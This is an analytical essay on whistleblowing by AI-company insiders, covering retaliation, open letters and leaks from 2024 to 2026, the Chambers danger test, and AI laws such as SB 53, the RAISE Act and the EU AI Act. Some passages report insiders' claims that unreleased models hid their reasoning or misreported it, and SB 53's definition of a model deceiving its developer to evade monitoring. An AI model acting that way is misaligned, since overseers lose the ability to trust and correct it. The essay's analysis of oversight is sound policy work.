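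The job market is also small, since only a few companies train the most advanced models. Beri and Baker describe the industry as tight-knit, which makes it easier for a reputation as a leaker to follow someone. They found that reporting harmed the careers of 43–57% of their 30 whistleblowers and helped 17–30%. Outcomes were also mixed in AIWI's six named cases, which come from AI and other technology companies. Three of the six people founded organizations that now work on holding AI companies to account. Lukasz Krupski, one of the six, won two legal cases after raising safety concerns at Tesla and received about £10,000, but he remains unemployed.

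Insiders seem to expect quiet punishment more than dismissal. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes one who said that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another did not know their company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking about them.

Companies have reduced some of these burdens of reporting on paper. OpenAI expanded its policy on raising concerns in January 2026, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rated it the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies. But The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws that contain whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets.

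There are few figures on what AI staff would do. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a policy paper, mentions anonymous surveys in which employees said they feared retaliation. AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey for staff at six companies. It covers barriers to speaking up and how companies handle concerns, and AIWI plans to publish the results. Even a good survey would mostly measure intentions, and the people most worried about being identified may be the least likely to fill it in.

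### A researcher in a state programme

A researcher who finds the undeclared run in a government laboratory probably has no equity to lose, but secrecy law may make it a crime to tell anyone outside. Intelligence was the most common industry in Beri and Baker's sample, with 20% of cases. Two of the four whistleblowers who sought anonymity, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, had leaked classified documents, and both lost their anonymity and went to prison. Fear of legal consequences discouraged at least 17% of the whole sample, though they all reported anyway. The share could be much higher among people who stayed silent.

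She also has fewer people to tell. If the government ordered the run, an internal inspector may be unable or unwilling to stop it, and the body that could might be an international office or a rival government. Her colleagues, and perhaps her family, may see telling either as treason. Among the federal employees Dungan and colleagues studied, loyalty was associated with less reporting, even though the wrongs were mostly waste. Loyalty to a country that believes it is in a race with an enemy is presumably much stronger.

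Her own view of the run may differ for the same reason. An engineer in a company can see its secret run as a bid for profit. She may believe that it protects her country and that the other side is cheating too. Social consensus would then score 1 or 2 among the people around her, even if nearly everyone abroad condemned the breach.

### What insiders have done so far

If the pessimist is right, we would expect AI staff to rarely disclose hidden wrongdoing, particularly when they would suffer for it. Consistent with this, most of their public acts have been warnings rather than disclosures.

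In the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies to let staff raise concerns about AI risk without punishment. The signatories did not reveal any particular danger. Those who had already left had little to lose by signing, although Neel Nanda signed while working at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo's refusal and the July 2024 complaint did reveal hidden facts, but these concerned OpenAI's contracts with its staff.

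Anonymous insiders have revealed more. AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which they went to journalists. In one, staff said that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. Others involved images of child abuse or chatbots that behaved romantically with children. These insiders seem to have faced few consequences, since the reports didn't name them. Many of the cases concern harms to identifiable people, as the pessimist would expect, but AIWI chose its cases from a list of more than 70, so the mix is weak evidence for that view.

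At least two OpenAI employees also told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, months before one of the incidents of 2026. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this from a letter by twenty members of Congress, who cite The New York Times. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. This case is the closest to the AI engineer's, because the two employees described a specific practice and reported it before anyone outside had suffered. It is unclear what consequences they faced.

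Staff have been much more willing to sign letters. Early in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed one urging limits on military uses of AI. They argued that the government's tactics worked only "if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*). By the same logic, a letter can raise social consensus by showing worried people how many colleagues agree with them.

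"Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026, drew even more signatures. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. It had 1,134 signatures at the start (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories revealed no secrets, and signing was safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter (Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape the wording (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

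Coxon's resignation six weeks later cost him more. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he kept equity in OpenAI. He later pledged to donate his equity. Despite the headline, Coxon was not a whistleblower under Near and Miceli's definition. He told Mills that he feared Anthropic would compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but had not seen it do so. He came closest to disclosing something hidden when he claimed that executives voice fears in private that they play down to the press.

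Zarkesh's November 2026 letter is also an opinion, in his case about how Anthropic's strategy had changed. He had left the company about three months earlier, after nearly two years there.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is harder to classify. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had argued inside the company against AI designs that would make a model's reasoning harder for people to read. OpenAI suspected them of leaking, examined their phones and fired them. It said they had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. If they are right, they lost their jobs for voicing opinions through channels they thought they could use.

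Whoever is right, the dismissals may affect how risky other employees think it is to report wrongdoing. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni tell the company's safety committees that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. The three have an interest in saying so, but the effect is plausible. An employee who cannot tell which conduct led to the dismissals would have to avoid anything similar to what the dismissed employees did.

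Yet insiders kept talking to reporters. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some said the models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. These accounts mix undisclosed facts with opinions about safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been clear that it might slow down or hold back, even at a cost.

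These acts fit the view that what people stand to lose matters at least as much as how serious they think the danger is. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" presumably feared the same catastrophe as Coxon. More than 1,200 signed that letter, which their employers endorsed, but only a few people gave up pay or jobs. Many signatories, though, may just have thought that resigning would do no good.

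We can learn less from the record about how many people would report a breach like the undeclared run, because for most of this period AI developers had few binding limits they could breach. The lack of such reports may mean that insiders stayed silent, or that they had nothing comparable to report.

### Why worried people stay quiet

Worried employees often say that a rival would be worse. Coxon, who disagrees, wrote that his colleagues at Anthropic felt they had to reach advanced AI first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Zarkesh calls this a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead, but writes that it makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might let the company fall behind.

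An AI engineer who thinks that his company's lead protects the world could have a moral motive not to report. He may worry more about what a report would do to the company than about his salary. In most of Beri and Baker's cases, by contrast, the whistleblower had little reason to protect the employer, and concern about the effect on the organization discouraged only two of the 30.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that he thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if his company leads and 12% if a rival does, and that reporting the run would make the rival 20 percentage points more likely to lead. Reporting would then raise the risk by 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 percentage points. That is 40 times the 0.01 points that stopping the run would remove, so he would stay silent out of concern for humanity.

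His answer depends almost entirely on the two-point gap between the companies. If the gap were below 0.05 points, reporting would lower the risk. The engineer is badly placed to judge the gap, because he likes his colleagues, owns shares in the company and has heard its case every day. Coxon told Mills that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes "excessive paranoia" that helped people justify pushing ahead. His calculation also ignores the effect on the agreement. If hidden breaches led other countries to abandon the limit, the damage could be much greater than the danger of one run.

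Another common reason is that a person has more influence from inside. Wiblin offers some support for this in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, arguing that staff who object loudly, and sometimes quit in public, can influence AI companies because the companies fear losing talent. But that influence depends on the company believing that staff might leave, so someone who will stay whatever happens has less of it.

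Wanting to keep one's influence is also a better reason to stay in a job than to stay silent, because the AI engineer could report anonymously and go on arguing for safety at work. He would lose his influence only if the company traced the report to him, so a secure reporting channel would considerably weaken this reason for silence. The reason is stronger for a senior researcher who takes part in decisions about training than for an engineer who only maintains the computing records.

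Others believe that the technology will come whatever they do, an attitude Coxon urged researchers to question. In the federal surveys, the most common reason for silence was the belief that nobody would do anything, and a worried AI employee may feel the same about the whole industry. That belief is more reasonable for general warnings than for the undeclared run, because a foreign government that learns of a specific breach has a strong reason to act on it.

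### How many reports it takes

Even if few insiders would report, one report may be enough. If 20 people know about the undeclared run and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The company can therefore run a large risk of discovery even if the pessimist is right that any one insider is unlikely to report.

The 20 colleagues' chances of reporting are not really independent, because they share the same managers, rumours and reasons for staying quiet. Suppose that in half of companies each person has a 0.5% chance of reporting, and in the other half a 9.5% chance. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one report falls to about 48%. Dismissals that frighten a whole workforce could therefore do more harm than the same fear among a few timid people.

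A developer can also restrict how many people know about a violation. If only five people in a state laboratory could tell that a run exceeded the limit, and each had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 23%.

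## How laws and treaty limits define a danger worth reporting

An AI engineer may decide that an undeclared training run is serious enough to report, but a court may later have to decide whether it was. Whistleblower laws protect only certain disclosures, so his employer may be free to dismiss him if the danger he reported falls outside the legal definition.

### A "substantial and specific danger"

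The best-known definition comes from the US Whistleblower Protection Act, which bars federal agencies from punishing an employee for disclosing what she reasonably believes is evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, serious waste, misuse of official power, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Congress did not define the last phrase. It left that to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals and also surveys them, and to the Federal Circuit, the court that reviews the board's decisions.

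The leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, who told a *Washington Post* reporter in 2003 that her force was too small to protect the public properly. The agency dismissed her the following year. The board upheld the dismissal because it thought she had only voiced a policy disagreement "over which reasonable minds might differ".

In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that the board had used the wrong test. The court listed three factors: how likely the harm is, when it may occur, and what its consequences would be. The first two affect whether the danger is specific, and the third affects whether it is substantial. The court would not protect someone who disclosed a danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions". It would protect a warning of harm in the near future much more readily than one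 of harm in the distant future.

The judges quoted two examples from a 1978 Senate report. An Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency is not doing enough to protect the environment gets no protection, but a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who alleges that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate is protected.

When the case returned two years later, the Federal Circuit ruled in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) that the law protected her statement that traffic accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. Accidents are a serious danger, she had named the cause, and the harm was certain because it had already occurred. In 2011, the board ordered the agency to give her back her job.

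The judges reviewed earlier cases and found that employees had won when they gave specific evidence of past harm or of circumstances that made harm likely soon. One employee had revealed that sandblasting at an Air Force site made him cough up blood. Another, who designed body armour, had complained that soldiers would face mines far more powerful than those he had been told to design for. He won by describing what was likely to happen to soldiers, so an employee does not always have to wait until someone is hurt.

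### The Chambers factors and moral intensity

The three factors match three of Jones's six components. The table applies them to the two engineers, using the 0.01% chance of catastrophe from the earlier invented example.

| Chambers factor | Jones's component | Forged valve test | Undeclared training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is the harm? | Probability of effect | Certain, because customers are already hurt | Unknown, perhaps 0.01% |
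| When may it occur? | Temporal immediacy | Now | In a few years, in decades, or never |
| What would it be? | Magnitude of consequences | Injuries to some customers | At worst, everyone's death |

The factors do not include social consensus, and the 2008 judges had a reason to omit it. A lawful policy counts as gross mismanagement only if no reasonable person could dispute that it is wrong. The board had applied this test to Chambers's warnings, but the judges held that it does not apply to disclosures of danger. An employee can therefore be protected for disclosing a danger even if the decision that caused it is debatable. This should help AI insiders, whose colleagues often disagree about the risk.

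Expert disagreement could still matter when a court asks whether the employee's belief was reasonable. She only has to show that a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reasonably reach the same conclusion, and where experts are split, a reasonable observer could side with those who are worried. The judges also thought Chambers's expertise in public safety made her belief more reasonable. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities could point to similar expertise, unlike an engineer who only maintains the computing records.

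The factors do not include proximity. A 1997 board decision, which the 2008 judges quoted, applied something like concentration of effect when it denied protection to anyone who reveals an "ill-defined peril that does not involve any particular person, place, or thing". A danger to everyone involves no particular person, although the AI engineer could at least name a particular training run.

### How the two engineers would fare

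Neither engineer works for the federal government, so the Whistleblower Protection Act would not cover them. But other US laws use nearly the same phrase, and the heater engineer would have little trouble meeting that standard because, like Chambers, she can show that people have already been harmed and can name the cause.

The AI engineer's danger is as substantial as any could be, but he may fail on the other two factors. The 800,000 expected deaths in the earlier example come from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm, but the Chambers judges did not describe any such calculation. They wrote that disclosing a harm that could occur only under improbable conditions should not earn protection, and they made no exception for very large harms. Read literally, this means a danger must be probable enough before its size matters.

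The reactor example suggests a more generous reading of "improbable". Suppose that a bad cooling system gives a reactor a 1% chance of a meltdown each year (an invented figure). The reactor will probably run safely for decades, yet the Senate committee thought the engineer who reported the cooling system deserved protection. "Improbable" therefore cannot mean only "unlikely to happen soon". The engineer has a stronger case because he can point to one faulty system and explain how its failure would release radiation.

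An AI insider could do something similar by reporting that a particular safeguard failed in a particular test and explaining what the model could do without it. A general warning that advanced AI may kill everyone is closer to the environmental employee's complaint. The AI engineer is in between, because he can identify the run but may not be able to explain how it would lead to a catastrophe.

### How AI laws define the danger

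Lawmakers have begun to write definitions specifically for AI. The table compares the main definitions as of December 2026. Under most of them, an insider can report either a danger or a breach of the rules.

| Law or bill | Danger that counts | Breach that counts without proof of danger |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" | Any violation of the act |
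| New York's RAISE Act | Same definition of catastrophic risk, but no employee protection in the act | None in the act; the state's general whistleblower law covers violations of law |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Violations of federal law in AI work; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, as one ground for going public | Infringements of the AI Act |

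The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a danger most exactly. It describes a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

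California's lawmakers set a single threshold that counts a serious injury the same as a death. The law treats any accident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries as catastrophic, whether it kills 51 people or everyone.

The definition covers only harm from a "single incident", so if a chatbot contributed to 200 suicides in 200 homes, none of them would count as a catastrophe. The faulty valve in the earlier example would not meet the definition either if it were an AI model. It would injure 50 people in all, when the definition requires more than 50, and the injuries would happen one home at a time.

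The lawmakers specified the size of the harm but not its probability. The AI engineer would have to guess whether a court would regard a 0.01% chance as "material". Even if it did, he would also have to show that the resulting danger was specific and substantial. California courts might use the Chambers factors to interpret those words, although federal decisions on a federal statute do not bind them.

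SB 53 also protects employees who report that their company has violated the act, for example by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or by ignoring its published safety framework. But the act does not limit the size of training runs. Its threshold of 10^26 operations only determines which developers have duties under it. A run above an internationally agreed limit would therefore break this law only if the company also breached one of those duties, such as by lying about the risk.

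The act also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Most of these involve actual harm, but one requires only that a model deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The version of this definition that applies to whistleblowing, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, covers any general-purpose model, with no minimum amount of computation. California's lawmakers thus accepted that such deception can be serious before it has hurt anyone.

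The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Under one clause, a fall in share value is not property damage, so a disclosure that cut a developer's market value by billions would not itself count as a catastrophe. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

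The original RAISE Act had a section protecting employees who reported dangers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act dropped it. An AI employee in New York therefore has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations and of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

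Both states exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If a federal laboratory lawfully conducted an oversized run, a researcher there could not call it a catastrophic risk under either act, whatever the model might do.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025. The bill would cover private AI workers nationwide, but it would keep the old phrase, so employees who warned of a danger would face much the same difficulty as before. The bill sets a lower bar for security lapses. An employee could report a lapse that might allow the theft of advanced AI, without having to show what the thief would do with it.

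The European rules depend least on danger. Under the AI Act, the EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report infringements of the act if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. Danger matters mainly if they go straight to the public, which the directive allows in cases of "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as a risk of irreversible damage. The AI Act also has the closest equivalent to the AI engineer's case: a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. This is only a duty to notify, and the act does not apply to AI that is exclusively for military or national security purposes.

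### Proposals for a looser standard

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what would happen if the US government took over the development of AI that matches humans at all cognitive tasks. Contractors on such a project could already report a substantial and specific danger under a 2013 defence law. She thinks such a danger might be hard to prove, because experts disagree about the risks of AI and it is hard to predict what form they will take or when. She suggests a rule, credited to H. Wu, that would protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that a disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident.

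Under the new test, the AI engineer would have to show only that reporting the run would probably make a catastrophe less likely, not that the run was likely to hurt anyone. Even reducing the risk from 0.01% to zero would count.

A standard for whistleblowers could be lower than the standard for shutting a project down, which makes sense if a report leads only to an inquiry. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly argues that the project's own staff should have to report a model's dangerous abilities well before these reach the level at which work must stop, so that managers have time to act.

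The first objection is that a looser standard would bring investigators many more weak or mistaken reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strict standard produces 20 reports a year, of which 10 are sound, and the loose one produces 200, of which 20 are sound. If investigators can examine only 50 reports and pick them at random, they will find all 10 sound reports under the strict standard but only about 5 under the loose one. They would have to examine more than 100 of the 200 to expect to find more than 10 sound ones. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office have enough staff and money to sift tips, and a looser standard would make those resources much more important.

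If an insider wrongly reported that his country had broken an agreement on AI, other countries might abandon their own restraint before anyone had checked. Some reports might also be dishonest. Hastings-Woodhouse, discussing a separate proposal to let any member of staff halt a training run, admits that someone could use this power to sabotage the project "under the guise of safety concern". She suggests requiring senior staff to approve any pause longer than an hour.

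Lawmakers often try to screen out such people by requiring reports to be in good faith. Lewis and Vandekerckhove (2013), in the *E-Journal of International and Comparative Labour Studies*, summarise Peter Bowal's case for dropping this requirement. He argues that it shifts attention from the message to the messenger. An employee who hates his manager may still be right about the training run.

Leaks are a harder problem. An employee who thinks all advanced AI is dangerous could reasonably believe that anything that slows his company makes a catastrophe less likely, and might claim protection for publishing the company's business secrets. He might also accidentally reveal something dangerous, because evidence that a model can help make a weapon may include the help it gave. A warning can be hard to separate from sensitive information, as in Chambers's case. Her warning included the number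 of officers on the parkway, from which anyone planning a crime could also learn how thinly the police patrolled the road. The judge who first heard her case found that she had revealed security information that she knew or should have known was sensitive.

Under the looser standard, judges would also have to assess whether a disclosure makes the world safer. A company could argue that exposing its training run helped a more reckless rival and so raised the risk. Courts now have to decide only whether someone reasonably saw a danger, but they might then have to decide whether that person reasonably judged how the disclosure would affect an international race.

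One response is to set the standard according to who receives the report. California's act covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with the power to investigate, but not to journalists. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's records law. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide, but needs "reasonable cause" to report to the authorities. The EU likewise sets a higher standard for going public. Rules like these could allow a low standard for confidential reports without protecting people who publish secrets, but they would not reduce the number of weak reports.

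### Reporting a breach instead of a danger

An agreed limit on training lets the AI engineer report a breach, which is easier to prove than a danger. He needs to show only that the run exceeded the limit and that nobody declared it. In Jones's terms, the breach has a probability of 100% because it has already happened, it is recent, and the countries that accepted the limit have agreed that exceeding it is wrong. The engineer's belief is also easier to defend as reasonable, because it rests on computing records rather than a forecast.

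The limit could help him in court too. Employees in the US federal system can report a violation of law without showing any danger, and the Federal Circuit noted in 2008 that even an imminent violation is enough. But a treaty mainly binds governments. If a country has not written the limit into its own law, or has exempted its state laboratories, a run can break the treaty without breaking any domestic rule, and the engineer must again argue that the run was dangerous. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who campaigned for a ban on nuclear weapons, wanted such a treaty to require each country to make reporting breaches a legal right and duty of its citizens.

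The limit must also be clear enough that colleagues cannot explain a breach away. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations (an invented figure), and a company trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 and then improves it with another 0.4 × 10^26. Its managers could argue that these were two separate runs, each legal. California's way of counting adds later modifications to the original training, which gives 1.2 × 10^26. With a rule like this, the engineer would know that he had seen a breach, when he might otherwise spend months wondering.

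### Whether a breach looks like a technicality

A clear breach may still seem trivial if the training run is only slightly above the limit. Bommasani and colleagues describe thresholds such as the amount of computation as "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommend ways to revise them. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation, an old limit may no longer separate dangerous runs from safe ones. Employees might then think that exceeding it is unlikely to hurt anyone.

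Psychologists who follow Elliot Turiel distinguish moral rules from conventions. In their studies, children usually say that hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking without raising a hand is wrong only if a rule forbids it. An engineer who sees the training limit as a convention will probably not risk his career over it. But a country that secretly exceeds the limit also breaks a promise that others are keeping, and an engineer who sees the breach as cheating may take it much more seriously. His view may depend on whether his country has told its staff what the limit is for.

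The workplace surveys are inconclusive. Federal employees reported dangers to health or safety more often than violations of law, while employees at the military base did the opposite. Neither survey separated harmless violations from harmful ones.

An experiment in Norway, which Lewis and Vandekerckhove also summarise, tested whether whistleblowing seems more legitimate when the wrong can be established from facts than when it depends on judgment. Marit Skivenes and Sissel Trygstad gave 1,940 municipal managers the same story, except that the misconduct was corruption for half of them and harassment for the other half. Corruption usually leaves harder evidence, yet the managers found whistleblowing about equally acceptable in both cases. Only senior managers found it less acceptable in the harassment case. This is weak evidence against the idea that a clear limit would make colleagues more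 supportive, because corruption and harassment differ in other ways, and both have obvious victims.

A more direct experiment would describe the same undeclared run to three groups of engineers. One group would read that the run might be dangerous, another that it exceeded an agreed limit, and the third both. If the second group were no more willing to report than the first, a limit would be useful mainly as legal protection.

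### Two insiders from secret weapons programmes

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear site near Dimona, gave photographs and details of its weapons work to the *Sunday Times* in 1986. Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he could not accuse his government of breaking a limit it had agreed to. He said instead that Israelis had a right to know about weapons their government had built in secret, and that he feared a nuclear war in the region.

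In 1987 the Soviet Union announced that it had stopped producing chemical weapons. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the Soviet and then the Russian chemical weapons programme, revealed in 1991 and 1992 that his institute had gone on developing new nerve agents while diplomats negotiated a worldwide ban. He emphasised this deception, but he also said that the institute was polluting its surroundings with toxic chemicals.

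Vanunu's case shows that a person may expose a weapons programme even when there is no agreed limit to cite. Mirzayanov's case is closer to the AI engineer's, but he had a second reason to speak because pollution was affecting people nearby. An engineer who finds an undeclared training run could point only to the broken promise and a danger that others dispute.
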